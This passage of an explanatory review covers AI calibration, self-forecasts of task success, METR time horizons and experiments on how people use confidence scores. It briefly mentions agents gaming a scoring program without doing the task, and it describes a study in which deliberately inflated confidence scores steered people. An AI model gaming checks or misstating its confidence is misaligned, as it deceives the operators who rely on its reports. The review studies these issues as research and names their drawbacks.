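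The forecasts fell during the work about as much on tasks the model solved as on tasks it failed, so a rule that stopped work when the forecast dropped would have stopped many successes. The drop looks like growing caution, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the forecasts end up below the true success rate. This fall seems to contradict the rising overconfidence in the Sonnet models. But Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy and told it to look for signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed. Whether forecasts rise or fall during a task may depend a good deal on how researchers ask.

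Asking models to find bugs instead of give a verdict lowered the calibration error on finished work from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt shifted all forecasts down by about the same amount. Platt scaling brought the error down to 0.01. But because the AUC was 0.58, the corrected forecasts probably all lie fairly close to 35%, so they would be almost perfectly calibrated but would hardly help anyone choose which repairs to accept. For the other two models, asking for bugs also improved the AUC, to 0.57 and 0.64, but neither gain was statistically significant.

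Combining several models' predictions wouldn't have solved the problem. Before starting the tasks, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of them, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Their errors were correlated, like the driving system's errors on a night trip.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and training can improve such forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step its chance of completing the whole task. The tasks were text-based household chores, text adventure games and purchases in a simulated shop. The training rewarded a low Brier score, measured against whether the attempt succeeded. On recorded attempts, the AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 for the chores, from 0.58 to 0.72 for the games and from 0.46 to 0.85 for the shop.

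Part of this improvement comes from the length of the attempt. Hathidara built a predictor from only the number of steps so far and the length of the model's output, and its AUC was 0.79 for chores, 0.86 for games and 0.80 for shopping. After he removed the influence of these two quantities, the trained model's AUC was 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, and the untrained model's was near 0.5 on all three.

Hathidara then separated the ability to tell which tasks the agent will fail from the ability to tell which of several attempts at the same task will fail. A single AUC mixes the two. After training on live household chores, the agent could, from its first step, recognise tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at picking out the failing attempts. What it learned resembles a competence statement more than a running check on its work. The evidence comes from small models, with one training run for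 each version of the live training.

### A horizon measured in human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a measure of a model's performance on whole tasks that an operator can consult in advance. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a human expert needs, regardless of how long the model takes.

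METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates time horizons. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Staff check suspicious runs for tricks that satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR then fits a curve in which the log of the odds of success falls linearly with the log of the human time. The horizons are the human times at which the fitted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

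On METR's older set of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The gap is wide because the success rate fell slowly as tasks got longer. Between the two horizons, the odds of success fell by a factor of 4, from 4 to 1 to even, while task length rose by a factor of almost 11. Each doubling of task length therefore cut the odds by only about a third.

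This is a much slower decline than independent errors would produce. If a model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, a success rate of 80% at 27 minutes would imply 50% at 84 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell to 50% only at 289 minutes, probably because failures concentrate on certain tasks, as the driving system's failures concentrate on night trips. METR's figures for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and varied on the rest.

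A 50% horizon is an average over tasks of that length, so the chance of success can vary from task to task, which affects how much a second attempt helps. If every task had an independent 50% chance, retrying the failed ones would raise the success rate to 75%. If a third always succeed, a third always fail and the rest succeed half the time, a second attempt raises the rate only from 50% to 58%, and no number of attempts can raise it above two thirds.

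METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks in January: METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the new set at 320 minutes. It later corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which probably explains the somewhat lower figure now in its data. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
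|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10 |

Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon barely changed. Someone who needs four successes in five would have gained almost nothing from switching to the newer model, though the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

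METR gives no figure for operators who need 99% reliability. Extending the older curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but that result reflects the shape of the curve more than the model's ability. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The task lengths are uncertain. In January, METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, reanalyses the data and finds that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times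 as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, so the trend is more certain than any single model's horizon.

### What task length leaves out

A time horizon describes competence within a broad field of work by a performance standard and one feature of the task, the time it takes a human. Human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty even within one field. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with 26 AI systems and allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to be nonlinear. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30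 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, such as 27 minutes, are also hard to estimate precisely, because a small change in success rate corresponds to a large change in task length.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less detailed data. It found similar growth but different horizons across these areas, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's own tasks are unusual in being self-contained and automatically checkable. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, because someone who already knows a project would often be faster. Agents performed substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

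How often AI agents succeed depends on the kind of work as well as the length of the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

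Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI systems can do in real work, because benchmarks favour tasks with clear-cut answers. OpenAI's figures suggest a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, far below the 12 hours that METR's tasks gave for a model released in February. But the two measure different things, since OpenAI's figures cover whatever its staff chose to delegate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, includes the company's warning that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the models' progress if staff now delegate harder work, and overstates it if they have learned to avoid work that agents do badly.

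METR has since widened its tests to include longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These appear in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

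## How people act on calibrated confidence scores

The decision guarantee for calibrated scores assumes that users set a threshold based on how bad each kind of error would be, then act on whether each score passes it. Few people calculate like this, and many know things about the case that the system doesn't. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which people see a machine's scores while making decisions.

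### Scores that guide reliance without raising accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, recruited 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict, from eight facts in old census records, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more. They made their own prediction, saw information from a machine-learning model, and then chose between their prediction and the model's. They earned 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Half of the participants saw the model's confidence score, which the researchers had found to match outcomes very well.

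The scores affected reliance as intended. People who saw them relied on the model much more when the score was above 80% and seemed to rely on it less when the score was below 60%, while people who didn't see them relied on it about equally often at every confidence level. The pattern held even when participants had to hand over a case without seeing the model's prediction.

But showing the scores did not significantly change the accuracy of participants' final predictions. On their own, participants were right in 65% of cases and the model was right in 75%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model and the participants found the same cases hard. People mostly agreed with the model already when its score was high, and their own predictions were no better than the model's when its score was low. If a model has a 55% chance of being right, rejecting its answer helps only people whose own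 chance is above 55%.

A person with different weaknesses could improve on the driving system's results. Suppose a safety driver judges the road correctly 90% of the time, both by day and at night. If the system decides by day, when it is right 97.5% of the time, and the driver decides at night, together they are right on 96% of images, compared with 90% for either alone.

Zhang and colleagues tried to create such an advantage by telling half of the participants that their model didn't have access to marital status, the most important of the eight facts. This made no significant difference, perhaps because the model without marital status was still almost as accurate as the full one (83% against 84% on test data). The experiment therefore didn't confirm the proposed explanation that scores help when people and machines err on different cases. It also had only nine participants in each of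 its eight combinations of conditions, so it could have missed a modest gain.

People don't always follow confidence scores when deciding whether to rely on an AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI teammates, and the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Zhang and colleagues had found no such benefit, but they tested only nine people, and their explanations instead showed how much each fact contributed to the prediction.

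### Inflated scores and better answers

If people respond to scores imperfectly, a designer could change the scores to suit them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising American cities in photographs, spotting sarcasm in online posts and predicting income. Each task had 32 two-choice questions. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then move their own marker.

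The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants. Its advice was right on 78% to 90% of questions, depending on the task, compared with 64% to 73% for people without advice. Its calibration error was 0.074, so its scores were only roughly calibrated.

People changed their response only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues used several thousand responses to train one small neural network to predict whether a person would move the marker and another to predict how far. They then used these networks to find the adjustment to the scores that should make people's final answers most accurate. The adjustment multiplies the logit of the recommended answer by α and adds β, which changes the confidence but not the recommendation. With both set to 1, for example, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.80 and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.96. The best setting overstated how likely the advice was to be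 correct.

In a test of the result, new American participants, 50 for each task, saw either the original or the inflated scores. On nearly all the tasks, advice improved accuracy more when the scores were inflated. In a repeat with British participants, inflating the scores raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities, or 5.2 overall. The combined American and British improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

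Inflated scores probably helped because people gave too little weight to advice that was better than their own judgment, and the inflation led them to use more of it. This fits the larger gains for paintings and cities, where the advice was most accurate. Inflation would be much less helpful if the adviser were worse than the person. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

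Inflating the score also harms anyone who does use it as a probability. An operator who assigns a loss of 1 to stopping and 20 to driving into an obstacle needs a score above 0.95 to drive on. If the display turns a calibrated 0.9 into 0.96, this operator drives on, and the average loss per image is 2 instead of 1.

### Correcting for how people weigh probabilities

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed in economics and psychology, describes one way in which people misread probabilities. They tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula for the perceived probability is

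w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 and a lower γ means more distortion. With γ = 0.71, an estimate from a survey of Americans, a 90% chance feels like 79% and a 10% chance feels like 17%. To make a 90% chance feel like 90%, a display would have to show about 97%.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested calibration with and without a correction of this kind, which was an approximate inverse of the formula. In one experiment, 150 people saw a forecast of rain on each of 20 days and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers. They read about 20 borrowers and rated how likely they were to approve each loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could revise their rating. Participants learned the outcome each time and rated their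 trust in the system.

Each participant saw one of five versions of the scores: the raw output of a neural network, the same output after isotonic regression, either of these with the prospect-theory correction, or a control version whose outcomes were random. Isotonic regression reduced the calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans.

Calibration alone hardly changed people's decisions. Compared with raw scores, calibrated scores slightly raised the correlation between people's ratings and the predictions in the rain experiment and slightly lowered it in the loan experiment. Calibrated scores with the prospect-theory correction gave the highest correlation in both experiments. The difference from every other version was statistically significant, except that in the loan experiment they did not differ significantly from uncalibrated scores with the same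 correction.

Stated trust did not differ significantly among the four versions with real outcomes. One reason may be that 20 cases are too few for people to notice better calibration. The raw rain forecasts were right about 79% of the time. Over 20 days, the standard error of that rate is about nine percentage points, roughly as large as the calibration error the researchers removed. Nizri and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's trust depended much more on a model's stated and observed accuracy than on the confidence score of each prediction.

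A higher correlation means that people's choices followed the predictions more closely, not that the choices were better. Someone planning a wedding might reasonably cancel at a 30% chance of rain, while someone planning a walk might still go at 60%. The correction also makes the displayed number uncalibrated, so it has the same drawback as inflation for users who calculate with it.

### Why a sensible rule can miss the best decisions

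People can also make bad decisions with calibrated scores without misjudging any probability. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, consider a person who has their own confidence about a case before seeing the machine's score, often based on information the machine lacks. They call the person rational if more confidence, from either source, never makes them less willing to act. For example, a doctor who treats a patient when she and the machine are both 70% confident should also treat when both are 80% confident.

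They prove that such a person may be unable to reach the best decisions even if the machine's scores are perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative. To see why, suppose the driving system gives a score of 0.9 to 1,000 images, as before, and 0.7 to another 1,000. The safety driver feels sure that the path is clear by day and unsure at night. At night, street lamps dazzle the camera and lower its scores, but the lit roads are usually clear. Unlit roads get high scores because the obstacles are hard to see.

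| Driver's own confidence | Score | Images | Path is clear | Average cost of driving on | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 0.7 | 300 | 90% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unsure | 0.9 | 200 | 60% | 2 | 1 |
| Sure | 0.7 | 700 | 61% | 1.93 | 1 |
| Sure | 0.9 | 800 | 97.5% | 0.125 | 1 |

Both scores are calibrated, since the path is clear on 700 of the 1,000 images scored 0.7 and on 900 of the 1,000 scored 0.9. The driver's feeling is also informative, but only slightly. The path is clear on 81% of the images where the driver feels sure and on 78% of those where the driver feels unsure.

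The best policy is to drive on in the first and last rows and stop in the other two, for an average loss of 0.575 per image. But under this policy an unsure driver would drive on at 0.7 and stop at 0.9, which means trusting the lower score more. A rational driver who drives on in the first row must drive on in every row, for an average loss of 1. The best rational rule is to drive on only when sure and the score is 0.9, for an average loss of 0.65.

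Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that infinitely many such situations exist. The problem can arise even if the score is the exact probability given everything the machine sees, because the person's confidence may depend on things the machine doesn't see. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

### Aligning the score with the person

To rule out such cases, they propose a condition called human alignment. Let h be the person's own confidence and s the machine's score. The score is perfectly aligned if, whenever h ≤ h′ and s ≤ s′,

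P(clear | h, s) ≤ P(clear | h′, s′).

The condition requires that the chance of a clear path never fall when the driver's confidence and the machine's each rise or stay the same. The table violates it by 0.3, because for an unsure driver the chance of a clear path is 90% at a score of 0.7 but 60% at 0.9.

Under perfect alignment, some rational rule is as good as the best possible rule based on the two confidences. Small violations lead to only a small loss from using a rational rule. With the driving costs used here, that loss is at most seven times the largest violation, so if the largest violation is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.07 per image.

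One way to get alignment is multicalibration with the person's confidence levels as the groups. A score of 0.9 then means a 90% chance whether the driver is sure or unsure. The alignment condition holds because a higher score always means a higher chance, and the driver's own confidence doesn't change the chance at a given score. In the example, the system would replace the four scores with 0.9, 0.6, 0.61 and 0.975, and a driver who drove on when the score was above 0.8 would get the best average loss, 0.575.

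This method requires the person to state their confidence before seeing the score, and the system needs enough labelled outcomes at each confidence level to correct its scores. Most systems show everyone the same score, so they cannot use this method.

The theory of Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez doesn't quite explain why uncalibrated scores helped people in the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, though they offer it partly for that purpose. Alignment depends only on the order of the scores, and inflating the scores in those experiments didn't change their order, so it couldn't have repaired a violation of alignment. The gains are easier to explain if people had been giving good advice too little weight.

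The first test of the theory used 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans on the same four tasks. People moved their answers further toward "yes" as the score rose, whatever their initial confidence, which supports the assumption that they follow a rational rule. Advice helped them rank cases better in all four tasks, but they outperformed the machine alone only in recognising cities, the task with the best-aligned scores. This is weak evidence that alignment helps, since the tasks differ in many other ways. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez called for a controlled experiment and urged caution until one is done.

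### The card game

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people online to play a card game, and used the data from 302 of them only to correct the AI's confidence scores. In each of 24 rounds, the computer showed a player 21 cards from a pile of 65 and drew one card at random from the whole pile. The player guessed whether the card was red or black and said how confident they were, then saw the AI's estimated chance of red and could revise both answers.

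The AI was perfectly calibrated by design. Each of its scores applied to two piles, one with more red cards than the score implied and one with correspondingly fewer. The experiment varied alignment by changing which cards players saw. In the low-alignment group, players saw too many red cards from the pile with fewer reds and too few from the pile with more, so at a given score they tended to be more confident in red for the pile with fewer reds. A second group saw cards skewed in the opposite direction, and a third saw an unbiased sample.

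| Group | Largest alignment violation | Measured calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased cards | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Cards skewed away from the score | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Cards skewed toward the score | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Same skewed cards, multicalibrated scores | 0.12 | 0.033 |

When players' first guess was not the best one for the pile, the two better-aligned groups ended with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than the low-alignment group. Yet the low-alignment group had a lower measured calibration error than either of them, so someone choosing a system by calibration error would have picked the scores that helped these players least.

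However, the groups differed in more than alignment. Players who had seen misleading cards may have been harder to persuade because they were more confident in a wrong guess. The comparison between the last two groups is cleaner because they saw the same kinds of cards and differed only in the scores they received. Multicalibration cut the largest violation from 0.20 to 0.12 but improved players' final guesses by only about two percentage points. The evidence for that gain was strong in rounds where the first guess was right and weak where it was wrong.

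The theorem also explains little of the difference between groups. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated how well the best rational rule would have done in each group, and the results were almost the same. The larger differences in what players achieved must therefore come mostly from how they used the scores.

### Learning the best rule from experience

An operator uses the same system many times and could learn from the outcomes. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (May 2026), Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez ask how much alignment helps with this learning. They measure regret, the total amount by which a learner's decisions over T cases fall short of the best rule.

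Without alignment, a learner has to find out separately what to do for each combination of their own confidence and the system's score. Four levels of confidence and ten scores make 40 combinations. With H confidence levels and S scores, for any learning method there is a problem on which its expected regret over T decisions is at least on the order of √(H × S × T). A system with more finely graded scores can therefore be harder to learn to use.

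With perfect alignment, the learner needs only one threshold for each level of its own confidence. After each outcome, it checks how every possible threshold would have performed in past cases at the same confidence level, and uses the best one next time. Because each outcome gives information about every threshold, regret grows at most on the order of √(H × T × log T), regardless of the number of scores.

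The researchers replayed the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks in random order, 100 times each. Their method had lower regret than one that assumed nothing about alignment, except on income prediction. Two older methods that also exploit rising probabilities did about as well as theirs. The data weren't perfectly aligned, but in most cases, though not for income prediction, the chance of a positive outcome rose roughly with the score at each level of human confidence, which was enough for the method to reduce regret.

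The learners in these tests were algorithms, and people may learn differently. The analysis also assumes that the learner sees the outcome after every decision. A driver who stops can usually see whether the road was blocked, but a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the borrower would have repaid.

### Low scores for different kinds of error

A low score can mean that a case is hard, or that it lies outside what the system was built for. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues tested whether this difference matters to people who monitor a classifier. Their 130 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, had 18 seconds to check 15 animal pictures that a model had labelled as cats or dogs. Green borders marked confidence of 80% or more, and yellow borders marked lower confidence. Each screen had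 five wrong labels, all with yellow borders. Half of the participants saw mislabelled cats and dogs, and the other half saw mislabelled squirrels and other small mammals, for which the model had no label.

The researchers expected people to trust the second model more and correct it better. Participants did report a better understanding of how it worked (p = 0.039), but they didn't rate its performance higher or say they would rely on it more. They corrected its errors faster but corrected fewer of them. Both groups had the same number of errors and the same warnings, so the difference depended on the reasons for the low scores. However, only the second group had to recognise a third kind of animal, so the study can't separate people's reaction to the type of error from the difficulty of correcting it.

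### Trained operators

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were lay people who worked for half an hour or less, for a few dollars, so the size of the effects probably doesn't carry over to people who use a system for a living. Inflated scores are the clearest example. If a system displays 0.96 on predictions that are right 90% of the time, an operator would expect eight errors in 200 predictions, see about 20, and start to discount the scores. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave people no feedback on individual questions, tested no experts, and left it to later research to study how people adapt.

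The value of γ may also differ, since Nizri and colleagues took theirs from a general survey. Someone who compares scores with outcomes every day may misread probabilities less than survey respondents do, or differently, so a correction fitted to the public could make that person's decisions worse.

Trained operators may also gain more from ordinary scores than the participants in the income experiment did. They often have information the machine lacks, such as a radio report or a patient's manner, so they are more likely to err on different cases than the machine does. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which assistance that included confidence scores led to more accurate diagnoses than assistance without them.

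The same private information makes the alignment theorem more relevant to experts. The theorem assumes only that people have their own confidence and follow a rational rule, so it also applies to those who are trained and careful. A hospital could check for the problem by recording doctors' confidence before they see the score and comparing it with the outcomes, if it has enough cases at each level.

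People in these experiments always decided how much to rely on the machine with a particular case in front of them, so the results don't cover decisions made in advance, such as whether to run the cars after sunset.

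## What operators need to know before and during use

Operators make three decisions about a system: whether to give it a task in a given place, how much freedom to allow it there, and whether to accept a particular output. Someone who sees a confidence score is already making the third decision, and other people have usually made the first two, which are larger. For a driving system, a transport company has decided to run it on a certain route in a certain season, and a supervisor has decided whether a safety driver should ride along or watch several cars from an office.

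### Decisions that come before the first score

DARPA expected its programme on machine competence to help operators choose among the available machines, set the level of autonomy, and adapt a machine's behaviour to the operating conditions. Operators choose a machine and set its autonomy before it has produced any output. In DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), the programme manager, Jiangying Zhou, asked under what conditions to let the machine do its job, when to supervise it, and which machines suit the task best.

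Confidence scores come too late for decisions operators must make before use, such as staffing, and better scores would not change this. Suppose an engineer corrected a driving system so that it scored daylight images 0.975 and night images 0.6, and the car requested help from a remote supervisor for every image scored below 0.8. With the original mix of images, 20% of them dark, the supervisor would get 200 requests per 1,000 images. On winter evenings, when 70% are dark, there would be 700. The company has to hire enough supervisors before the evening begins, and someone who can watch several cars at the lower rate may be unable to watch even one at the higher rate.

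Operators need a statement about the system to make these decisions. In several experiments, people learned or were told where a system works and fails, and the results indicate what such a statement should contain.

### Conditions a person can recognise

Operators can plan around a failure region only if they can tell when a case falls inside it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested which regions people can learn in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*. Participants on Mechanical Turk worked on a simulated assembly line, where an AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead press a button that gave the right answer but earned them nothing. Participants could not judge the objects themselves, so they could make money only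 by learning when Marvin was wrong. In one version, it was wrong on every small circle and right on everything else.

People learned from the feedback, but slowly. One participant rejected Marvin's answers on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones, and made most of their wrong choices before the 45th object. Groups of 25 played versions with different failure regions. They earned more when one description covered the region, such as red squares, than when it needed two descriptions, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features.

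Bansal and colleagues also made the regions fuzzy. When Marvin was wrong on 70% or 85% of the objects inside the region and never outside it, participants still improved over time. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects inside and 15% of those outside, the share of participants who made the best choice stayed close to half.

Weak incentives may explain part of that failure. Accepting pays on average only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right. Outside the fuzzy region the chance was 85%, so accepting earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the clean version. Someone who gave up and pressed the button every time lost very little. The researchers also dropped the lowest-earning quarter of participants to remove people who weren't trying. This probably removed some who tried and failed, so the other results may look better than they should.

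The driving system also makes errors on both sides of the boundary, on 2.5% of daylight images and 40% of night images. If patterns like this are hard to learn from experience, that is a good reason to tell operators about them. According to the abstract of *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors conference paper, few studies have compared how different patterns of AI errors affect people.

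Operators who know the conditions under which an AI fails can also change the situation to avoid the failure. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which participants worked with an AI in a simulated battle. The researchers had planted failures in the AI, such as making it stop attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. Participants who understood such a rule made better choices about when to use the AI. They could also position their own units to draw enemies out of that quadrant, a tactic they could not have learned from a confidence score. These participants may simply have been better players, so the comparison doesn't prove that the knowledge caused the improvement.

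### The kind of failure

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people where an AI fails. They recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers plus a note whenever an item belonged to a group on which the AI did badly. A typical note gave the AI's accuracy on that type of item as 20%.

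The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that, of the 30 items each participant judged, it was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary ones, 2 of the 5 in one weak group and 1 of the 5 in another. For hotel reviews, the weak groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. For birds, they were pairs of similar species, such as two kinds of woodpecker.

On two of the three tasks, people who saw the AI's answers and the notes beat people who worked alone, by 6 to 22 percentage points on reviews and 0 to 16 on birds (95% intervals). They were not significantly better overall than people who saw the AI's answers without notes. On satellite images, the three groups did about equally well, probably because people working alone were already right about 90% of the time.

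The notes helped most with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people without AI, and the notes removed this harm. People could tell the two woodpeckers apart once they knew not to trust the AI.

The notes did not improve accuracy on the groups of hotel reviews they described. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. But each review was either genuine or fake, so on reviews with many exclamation marks, where the AI was right 20% of the time, a user who always picked the opposite answer would have been right 80% of the time. People working alone were right on only about 56% of all reviews. A note that gave the direction of the error, for example that the AI tends to mistake genuine reviews of this type for fakes, might have made the right response clear.

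*A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (Frasca and Scheutz, 2022) proposes that a robot simulate a task beforehand to estimate its chance of success, where it is most likely to fail and how long the task will take. If an operator knows only that a delivery robot succeeds 80% of the time, they can only accept or refuse that risk. If they also know that it usually fails at the stairs, they can send someone there.

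### Few rules, taught in advance

Operators have to remember a statement of an AI's competence, or have it at hand, when they need it. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for producing and teaching short rules about when to rely on an AI. In an earlier study by the same group, participants had to work out from examples where the AI was weak, and only half described those areas correctly. Those who did made significantly better decisions.

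In the new study, 25 people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs, with and without an AI's help. An algorithm used their answers to find ten groups of photographs where people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model compared the photographs inside and outside each group and described the group in a sentence, for example as driving at night on a clear, uncongested highway. New participants went through the groups one at a time. For each, they judged an example, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then read the description, how accurate people and the AI were on that group, and advice to use or ignore the AI.

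Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on about 50 people per condition. They also tried showing the advice on screen during the task, with and without the lessons. They repeated the experiment with multiple-choice exam questions and seven rules.

| | Traffic lights: right answers | Exam questions: right answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
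| With the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With the AI, after lessons, with advice on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With the AI, advice on screen only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points compared with using the AI without training, the only significant improvement (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). A group that practised on examples with feedback but got no descriptions of regions reached 80.4%. The gap of about two points between the two kinds of training could be due to chance, so the study supports training in general more strongly than the written rules.

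The lessons had no effect on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues point out that the AI was far better than people at these, and that its explanations often already made clear that it couldn't answer. Accuracy fell by five points among people who saw only the on-screen advice, though this could be chance (p = 0.101). On-screen advice greatly increased reliance on the AI in only one comparison. In the traffic light task, people who had taken the lessons used the AI's answer on 26% of photographs without the advice and 67% with it, but the advice did not make them right more often. In the other comparisons, reliance changed by about six points at most, and on exam questions it fell.

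All the participants, including those without lessons, first read a card showing the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of photograph. According to the card, the AI was right on 90% of photographs with more than five traffic lights, 62% of those with one to four, and 86% of those with none. An operator cannot apply these figures directly, because they are trying to find out whether the photograph contains a traffic light.

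However, these figures can be converted to show how often each of the AI's answers is right. If half of the photographs contained one to four lights and half contained none, the AI would be right 82% of the time when it reported a light and 69% of the time when it reported none. Anyone can act on this by checking more carefully when the AI reports no light. The people who write a statement have the data needed for this conversion, which readers usually lack.

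### A standard, and the costs behind it

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) defines a machine's competence relative to a standard that an evaluator sets. Gautam (2022) likewise describes a robot's self-assessment as comparing an estimate of its performance with a performance standard.

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports an experiment in which 155 Mechanical Turk participants guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. They could steer it themselves, let it drive or abort the task. Debris could knock the robot off course when it drove itself, and falling into a crater ended the task. Participants started each task with 5 points and lost all 5 for falling into a crater, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each move they steered.

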